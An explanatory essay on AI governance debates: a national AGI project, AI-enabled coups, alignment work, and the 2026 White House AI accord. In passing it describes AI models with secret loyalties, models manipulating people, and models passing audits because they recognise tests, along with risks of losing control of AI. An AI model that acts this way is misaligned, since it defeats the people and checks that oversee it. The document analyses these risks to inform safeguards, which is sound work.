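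A merger would also end the race between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Hastings-Woodhouse sees an advantage in ending this race, because a single project could set one list of dangers that require a pause without the risk that a less careful American lab would overtake it. She points out that Anthropic's safety policy, as it stood in 2025, let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

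Fewer projects might also mean fewer chances of disaster. If three labs each had an independent 5% chance of building an AI that nobody could control, the chance that at least one did so would be about 14%. But labs use similar methods, so they would often succeed or fail together, and a single rushed project might carry a risk above 5%.

Forethought thinks regulation could prevent much of the harm from domestic competition, and that competition has some benefits. Companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. But such a young field is hard to regulate well. The government's improvised controls in 2026 restrained several companies at once but mostly covered model releases, not research inside the labs.

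The effect on the American lead is harder to predict. If three equal labs pooled their chips, they could use three times as much computing power in a training run, equal to about a year of growth at Aschenbrenner's rate. In practice the gain would be smaller, because labs need many of their chips to serve customers. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel it, and China might speed up in response. Officials who had promised to beat China might also be reluctant to use a longer lead to pause.

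### Who would be in command

Aschenbrenner asks readers of Situational Awareness to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal. He thinks a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He also has little faith in the boards that labs set up to restrain themselves, which he says collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

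Aschenbrenner would rather rely on the institutions that already control the armed forces, including courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-tested institutions more than new designs. Dubach quotes Aschenbrenner in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* as saying that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years", including through technological revolutions.

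*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is less confident that existing checks would be enough, since nobody designed them for superintelligence. It recommends something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked. But in the nuclear system the president alone decides, and nobody in the government or the military can countermand the decision. Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon* recounts that Richard Nixon kept this power until he resigned, although he had become angry and paranoid as his presidency fell apart. Copying this system would put an elected person in charge of superintelligence without dividing the power.

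### When orders no longer need people

A president who wanted to cancel an election would need soldiers to guard the streets, police to arrest opponents, and officials to carry out the paperwork. Any of them could refuse, stall or tell a journalist. *liberty by design* calls such checks implicit guardrails. Institutions often obey the law partly because their employees might refuse to break it, and automating their work would remove that check.

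Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that everyone goes along is about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%. Real people influence each other, so the true figures could be very different, but an order that needs fewer people is still easier to carry out.

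In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems personally loyal to them. Developers could build a secret loyalty into a model that the government and the army then adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

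A single project would make hidden loyalties and exclusive access easier to achieve. No other American lab would have similar AI, and the project would not have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. Fewer independent experts would be able to find a hidden loyalty. The project would also be closer to the White House, because a president can give more attention to one project than to five.

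Aschenbrenner's reply about American institutions does not address this problem. Earlier weapons gave governments more force, but people still had to use them on a leader's behalf. Aschenbrenner concedes the point about companies in a footnote, where he says a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president whose army had replaced most of its soldiers with AI would be in the same position.

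But he is right that leaving superintelligence to companies would also be dangerous. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and Forethought accepts that power might become very concentrated even with several projects. Competing companies are also an unreliable check on the government, since the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused its terms.

Some of the lost checks might be replaceable. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and outside experts could test it for hidden loyalties. But whoever controlled a single project could cancel the tests and retrain the model. Forethought makes a similar point about rules requiring the project to share its technology. A company in a competitive market sells its products because it needs the money, but a monopoly would share its technology only as long as its leaders kept to the policy.

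### How much the other risks matter

Forethought's analysis puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many others would estimate. Someone more worried about misalignment might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to end racing between domestic developers.

Yet Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, do fear misalignment more and still reject a national project, favouring a worldwide halt. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rates four possible futures by how dangerous each would be.

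| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

By these ratings, a national project would make misuse less likely but war and tyranny more likely, and it would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI. The ratings are only judgements, and they compare the project with lightly regulated companies, not with the stricter alternative that Forethought prefers.

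Barnett and Scher also list seven ways a national project could fail. China could overtake it, dangerous AI could spread to terrorists, rivals could go to war, or progress could stall. The AI could be misaligned, superintelligence could fail to give a decisive advantage, or someone could use the project to seize power. If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each failure, its chance of avoiding all seven would be 48%. Some failures, such as stalled progress, would waste money but hurt nobody. Barnett and Scher do see one advantage in a merger, because a government that decided to halt AI development at home would have fewer developers to stop.

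When the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project, the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that it would be a "suicide race". *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) argues that AGI could improve itself beyond anyone's control. Instead, he wants the US to build "Tool AI" for science, medicine, industry and defence.

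If Tegmark is right, private labs should not build AGI either, so his argument is little help in choosing between them and a government project. He also claims a scientific consensus that does not exist. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes the danger seriously, finds little agreement on how hard alignment will be.

### Manhattan, Apollo and Warp Speed

The Manhattan Project has serious weaknesses as a model for organising AGI development, although it is a good precedent for speed and secrecy. The government brought scarce experts together, spent enormous sums and kept the work secret. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president wasn't told, which he doesn't want to repeat.

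| Effort | Goal | Who organised the work | Who used the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A working atomic bomb | The army, in secret | The military |
| Apollo | People on the Moon | A civilian agency, in public | The government, with commercial spin-offs |
| Operation Warp Speed | Covid vaccines, as fast as possible | Private companies with government support | The public |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | No agreed finishing point | Competing private labs | Consumers, companies and governments |

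A test could show whether an atomic bomb worked, but people still disagree about what would count as AGI. The bomb also had one customer and no commercial use, so the government lost no sales by keeping it secret. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses of superintelligence to follow once the most dangerous period is over, as Boeing built bombers for the military before using the technology in its 707 airliner. But AI companies already have customers, so a secret project would have to stop selling them better models or develop its best models separately. Either choice would give up some of the revenue that now pays for chips.

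The Apollo programme appeals as a model to people who want a national effort without the secrecy. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, make this case in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They warn that a secret military project would destroy public trust in AI. They compare AI to nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but suffered from its association with weapons. They also warn that secrecy would concentrate power, and they think the country will benefit most by leading in many uses of AI, not just in defence.

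Their programme would pay for AI education, advice for small businesses, safety research, power stations and a national data collection, and would support AI designs that private labs neglect. This is close to what some people call public AI, which governments fund for public purposes. Private labs would keep operating, so the programme would concentrate less power than a merger would, but it would not end the race between them.

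The programme is much broader than Apollo, which had one goal that everyone could recognise. Chessen and Martell also reject the idea that AGI could be a "wonder weapon". If they are right, wide adoption of AGI matters more than who builds it first. But if an intelligence explosion could give one lab overwhelming power within a year, better schools and business advice would do little to control that lab.

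In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes a smaller role for the state. The government would set the goal, an AI that can make ten years of progress in AI research in a single year, and define tests for it. It would help with computing power and security, and fund a few ambitious projects, while companies did most of the research. Laye cites a workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts, who were sceptical that the government could manage the work directly because most of the leading researchers are at private labs.

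Warp Speed fits the way companies develop AI better than the Manhattan Project does, but its purpose was to remove delays in making a product whose safety doctors could check in trials. Aschenbrenner wants a government project partly so that it can delay development. Laye was certain that his plan would reach its goal in a year, but the success of the vaccines is not evidence that it would.

### Rules that would let a project stop

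Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She asks what would make such a project less dangerous, and most of her seven safety features would help its leaders notice a danger and stop in time.

Technical staff would report on their models at regular intervals, after each large increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would go immediately to the president and the project's leaders through something like CRITIC, the alert system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

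Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. The instruction to stop would go through one person who had no contact with the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

A civilian board of experts in AI risk would have the final say, with legal power from Congress to forbid the project from training a larger model or using one for research. Before each major step, staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step was safe enough, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. She suggests learning from the board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities, which has up to five members and no more than three from the same party. If a supermajority meant two-thirds, a full board would need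 four votes, so one party could not approve a step by itself.

Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe. Others would plan for crises with rival countries and develop ways to verify a treaty, in case the project had to give up on AGI. The board would limit what AI systems could do in automated research.

These rules would be hard to keep. Hastings-Woodhouse says nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that obeyed the rules would probably have to pause. Leaders who feared China was close behind might change the rules instead. The board would also judge only technical safety, and her proposal largely leaves out the concentration of power. A model that obeyed the president perfectly might pass every test and still remove the need for soldiers who could refuse an order.

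Forethought suggests limiting what a central project does. The project could handle only pretraining and safety testing, then give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt and sell those models. Alternatively, several labs could continue developing AI but would need a central body's approval to train much more capable models.

Forethought would also consider requiring the leading lab to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. At Aschenbrenner's growth rate for effective compute, this would keep competitors within about a year of the leader. But it would give spies more places to steal from, so it would work only if the government could protect several labs.

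### Sharing control with other countries

Aschenbrenner wants allies to join The Project. He compares this coalition to the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb and not to use it without each other's consent. He thinks allies would provide researchers, chips and a further check on American power, but he does not say what they could do if the US government ignored them.

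Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop the AI. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Releasing model weights or changing the AI's basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six founders.

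A government with superintelligence might ignore a vote, so the plan adds physical controls. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six would have to agree to unlock the model. Forethought isn't sure this is technically possible. The encryption would also give less protection once the founders had unlocked a model for use.

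The model for this plan is Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that countries can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competitors appeared and the Cold War ended. Unlike members of a joint AGI project, Intelsat's members never had to trust the United States with a technology that might let it overpower them.

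An international project could leave some AI development to others. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while encouraging AI that helps with forecasting or ethical reasoning. This would give companies less reason to oppose the project, if anyone can separate the dangerous abilities from the helpful ones.

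Forethought tentatively prefers its international plan to regulated private companies, a UN-led project or an American project. Its main doubts are that many governments acting together would make decisions slowly or badly, and that a monopoly might still abuse its power. China would probably not join at first, so the plan might not end the international race.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather keep AGI in companies that people around the world can invest in. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he points out that an American government project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal share and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates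 the coefficient for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

Both outcomes are very unequal, and the small difference between them concerns ownership more than control. In one of Bostrom's examples, founders' shares carry 1,000 votes each, so millions of small investors might have almost no say. He proposes that the US government promise not to nationalise the company and that some data centres be located abroad to make seizure harder. But he expects that enormous profits from an intelligence explosion would make the company a tempting target for politicians.

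## How alignment work should be organised

Whether companies or governments build the most capable AI, someone has to work out how to align it. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree about who should do that work, when to do most of it, how much to publish, and how to fund and staff it. The answers affect one another. For example, someone who expects AI to do most of the work in the final months will care more about who has the chips then than about how many researchers universities train now.

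### Who does the work

Teams inside the labs can study the newest models before anyone else, but they have to compete with the company's products for chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team, on which Aschenbrenner worked, illustrates the risk. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. That December, the team published its experiment in which weak models supervised stronger ones, and OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers.

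Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to 20%.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's total then grew 3.2-fold a year, the rate Aschenbrenner uses for training runs, the promised amount would be about 6% of the total after one year and 0.2% after four.

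Company teams can do good work. Anthropic's staff produced much of the most useful alignment research of 2026. But nobody outside OpenAI could stop it from breaking its promise, and any lab under commercial pressure could break one too.

Aschenbrenner would move alignment work into The Project, where officials could assign a large share of the chips to safety. They could also refuse, since military leaders who want a weapon sooner may be no more willing to give up chips than product managers at a company. The outcome would depend largely on the project's design and on who could overrule its leaders.

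Public institutes don't sell AI, so they have less reason than companies to neglect research that might delay a release. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also pays outsiders to work on alignment. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and offered grants of up to £1 million. ARIA, a British research agency, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple set up to seek mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do.

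These sums can pay for a good deal of theory but very little work on frontier models. In 2025, the four technology companies in Delisle's audit spent £15 million on data centres and other capital projects about every half hour.

Universities and non-profits are independent too, but they depend on the labs for access. When METR assessed Anthropic, for example, the company decided how much of the evidence the public could see. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that participants in an August dialogue generally agreed on the need for independent evaluators beyond the government institutes.

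An international laboratory is the most ambitious option. One of Rob Bensinger's readers pointed to the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in which a single international body would develop advanced AI and member countries would ban its development everywhere else. The reader admired the ambition but thought the plan left out many important parts. Countries might agree more easily on a laboratory that did only safety research, because it would not give any member a weapon. But it would need frontier models to study, which AI developers or their governments would have to provide.

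The main difficulty for alignment researchers is getting access to models if they work outside the labs, and staying independent if they work inside. A government could address both problems without merging the companies. It could require them to let outside researchers study their unreleased models.

### Early or near the end

Aschenbrenner wants labs to prepare now, but he plans to leave most of the alignment work until AI can do it. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Aschenbrenner assumes, without saying so, that an hour or a dollar spent on alignment achieves far more once AI systems are more advanced.

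Leaving alignment work until automated researchers can do it can look attractive because they could do it much faster. Six hundred people working for three years do 1,800 person-years of work. A million automated researchers, each doing as much in a day as a person does, would match that in about 16 hours. Later researchers could also study the actual systems they were worried about, instead of guessing from weaker ones.

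But the comparison counts only labour. Some experiments have to run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. People also need a way to check the million researchers' work, and they can't safely rely on those same researchers to invent one. The best candidates for early work are therefore those that would let people use automated help safely, such as tests for deception, secure computing clusters and staff who know how to judge the results. Whether automated alignment research can work at all is still in dispute, which is another reason not to postpone everything.

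Alignment work done late in AI development also requires time at that stage. Aschenbrenner therefore wants a developer to have a "margin of safety", a lead over rivals that it can use to slow down, although using that lead well is harder than it sounds.

Suppose a developer believes it is 12 months ahead. It expects to build three more models before superintelligence, and one of them will be the first that its present methods can't control, but it doesn't know which. Making that model safe would take six months of work on the model itself. If the developer divides its lead equally, each model gets four months, which is not enough. If it pauses for six months on each of the first two models, it has a two-in-three chance of catching the dangerous one but uses up its whole lead.

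The developer also has to guess how far ahead of its rivals it is. Suppose the true lead is equally likely to be 6, 12 or 18 months. With the shortest lead, a rival catches up after the first pause. This lowers the same plan's chance of success, averaged over the three possible leads, to five in nine, or about 56%. With the longest lead, the developer could have paused for all three models, but it can't know that.

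With a reliable test for danger, the developer would need only one six-month pause, which even the shortest lead allows. It would need an extra year of lead to be equally safe without the test. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that research on recognising a dangerous model may be as useful as a large lead, and that it should be done early.

Mowshowitz objects that a lead helps only if the developer uses it to pause, and that a developer will do so only if confident that the lead exists. In the example, a cautious developer would assume the shortest lead and pause once at most. A rival's next model also shows how much ground the developer lost by pausing, while nobody sees the disaster that a pause prevented. The real choice in 2026 would be harder than the one in the example, because Chinese models are only three to six months behind and American labs are often even closer to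 one another.

A developer could decide in advance, for instance by promising to pause whenever a model fails a particular test. This would help it resist pressure when that happens, but the Superalignment team's history shows that such a promise is worth little if nobody can enforce it.

### How much to publish

Some alignment research also makes AI more capable. Researchers began training models on people's ratings partly to make the models do what people wanted, and this also turned awkward text predictors into assistants that millions of people would pay for. Aschenbrenner thinks a rival could benefit from such work, so he would consider withholding some alignment research, even though he wants the field to advance quickly.

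Keeping alignment work secret makes sense if the leader can stay far enough ahead that no rival ever builds a superintelligence. If rivals are likely to build one anyway, how safely they do it matters to everyone. Suppose the leader and one rival each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of their AI, and a new method halves that risk. If the leader keeps the method secret, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 14.5%. If it shares the method, the chance is 9.75%. Sharing loses this advantage if the method also helps the rival catch up so fast that the leader has no time for its own safety work.

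Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. A lab that evaluates its own safety research has an interest in believing that it succeeded, and researchers who all use the same tests may miss the same problems. Secrecy would be especially risky for automated alignment research, because a few tired people inside one company might be the only ones checking a huge number of results.

The two sides have room to compromise because different kinds of research carry different risks. A description of how a model deceived its testers helps other labs look for the same behaviour but does little to help anyone build a stronger model, while a method for more efficient training mainly helps people build stronger models. Labs could publish failures and tests, share sensitive methods with vetted researchers and keep the rest private. One of Bensinger's readers likewise favoured a mixture of public and private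 discussion, since people can sometimes speak more frankly in private. But a company choosing what to withhold can hide embarrassing results along with dangerous ones, so someone outside it would have to review the choice.

### Money and people

Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the field, estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. The total is probably higher now. Anthropic alone has since moved more than 100 employees to safety and security, though some of them will work on computer security rather than alignment.

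Funding is harder to count. Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest charitable funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. The labs may spend much more internally, but the amount depends on what counts as safety work. Training a model to be honest and follow instructions also makes it a better product, so a company can easily describe ordinary product work as safety.

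Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea, an AI safety researcher, wants funders to move faster and prepare for automated safety research. If AI could do most research by 2027 or 2028, a grant for a five-year doctorate would produce results too late. Funders could instead reserve computing power, pay for tests with clear scores that automated researchers could work towards, and help safety groups learn to manage large numbers of AI agents. This spending would be poor value if automated researchers proved untrustworthy or arrived much later, though good tests would still be useful, so they are a safer purchase than a large block of computing time.

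Scher and colleagues consider a halt the only acceptable protection against misalignment and an AI takeover, and would keep it in place until people can develop superintelligence safely. Bensinger also wants a halt, and wants alignment research to continue during it.

One of his readers thought the field was already giving too much attention to policy. The reader wrote that none of the existing proposals looked promising, and that researchers who had committed to one would find it harder to discuss the technical problem with an open mind. The reader also thought there might be approaches to alignment nobody had considered.

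A funder can support both causes to some extent, because they mostly need different people, such as mathematicians for one and arms-control inspectors for the other. Cirstea and Scher and colleagues disagree more seriously about automating alignment research. An AI able to do that research could probably also do much of the work of making AI more capable, and Scher and colleagues want governments to halt development before anyone trains such a system. Cirstea's preparations would be most useful if the halt failed or came too late.

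### What the companies have promised

In mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the government to regulate every American frontier lab. According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he wanted rules on transparency, outside audits, and evaluators working permanently inside the labs. Sam Altman agreed and promised to accept such evaluators at OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

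Two weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories kept the outside audits but left out the permanent evaluators and any mention of slowing down. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have. On 3 December the companies and officials agreed on dates for these controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

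| Layer | Its purpose | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Check the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
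| Independent committee of the board | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, no government agency to supervise compliance and no certification system. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, have not signed it.

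Much of the accord's wording is also weak. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with the agreements that the US government negotiates with companies when a foreign investment might threaten national security, which must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They used the firmer "will" for a promise to meet regularly and develop standards. The article's most important criticism is that the accord does not change the companies' commercial reasons for pushing ahead.

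Other critics focus on what the signatories left undefined. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that companies can decide for themselves what safety means. Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, noted that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose any way to measure them. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can set the scope and scale of their own oversight.

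Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that the accord doesn't establish who is qualified to do an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire as its auditor the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit missed the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, and reports that state what the auditor did not examine. Her firm sells AI audits and could profit from stricter requirements, but the gaps she describes are real. The companies also don't have to publish the results (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*), so customers and outside researchers may never learn what an audit found.

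An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test its procedures require, but the results reveal little about a model's alignment if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. The December dates also gave companies only four weeks to hire an auditor, whereas METR needed eleven weeks at one company to reach conclusions it still considered uncertain. The accord covers checks on models, so a company could comply fully without devoting any more of its computing power to alignment research.

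The companies' record on earlier promises is mixed. Researchers used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the Biden White House in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 54%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights and had good reasons not to describe its security in public, but outsiders had no way to tell.

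There is a reasonable case for starting with an accord this loose. Detailed technical rules could soon be out of date, and National Law Review notes that the companies know things about their models that regulators don't. Finance and other regulated industries already accept that managers shouldn't be the only people who judge their own controls. The signatories also wrote that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. Although the accord has no penalties, its signatories have seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its best models, so few would want to ignore the White House openly.

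The accord's effect will depend on who sets the standards. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on it. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry create its own regulatory body for safety and security standards. Clayton used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers that can fine its members and expel them from the business. An AI equivalent without such powers would add little to the accord.

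Lawmakers could also set the standards themselves. Draft state and federal rules contain similar requirements for internal controls and outside auditors, and California was the first to pass a law, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Unlike the accord, a law can include penalties for companies that ignore it.
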